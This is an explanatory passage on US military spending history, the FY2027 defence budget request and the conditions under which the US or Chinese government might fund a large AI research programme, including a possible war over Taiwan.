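Total military spending can also grow enormously. American military spending reached 41% of GDP in 1945 and 14.2% in 1953, during the Korean War, according to *U.S. Defense Spending*, an online compilation of historical figures. Spending 14.2% of today's GDP would come to about $4.5 trillion a year.

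The Office of Management and Budget has requested $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, an increase of $441 billion. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* calls the increase the largest since the Korean War. An Apollo-size AI programme would take up 29% of that increase, so the United States could afford one if the government made it a high enough priority.

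So far, the Pentagon has put other priorities ahead of AI. The Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) reports that it wants more drones and air defences of the kind it used in the Iran war. The military's own AI infrastructure would get an amount equal to 1% of the proposed spending increase. A country at war tends to buy weapons it can use within months. Research on better AI would compete well for that money only if generals expected results before the war ended or feared that a rival would develop better AI first.

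Even in peacetime, fear of a rival automating AI research first could be enough to make governments fund it. If China appeared close, an American government might pay any price for research compute, even if it expected no sales, and a Chinese government might do the same if the United States appeared close. In a war over Taiwan, both governments might have nearly unlimited budgets for AI but very few new chips to buy, because factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips.
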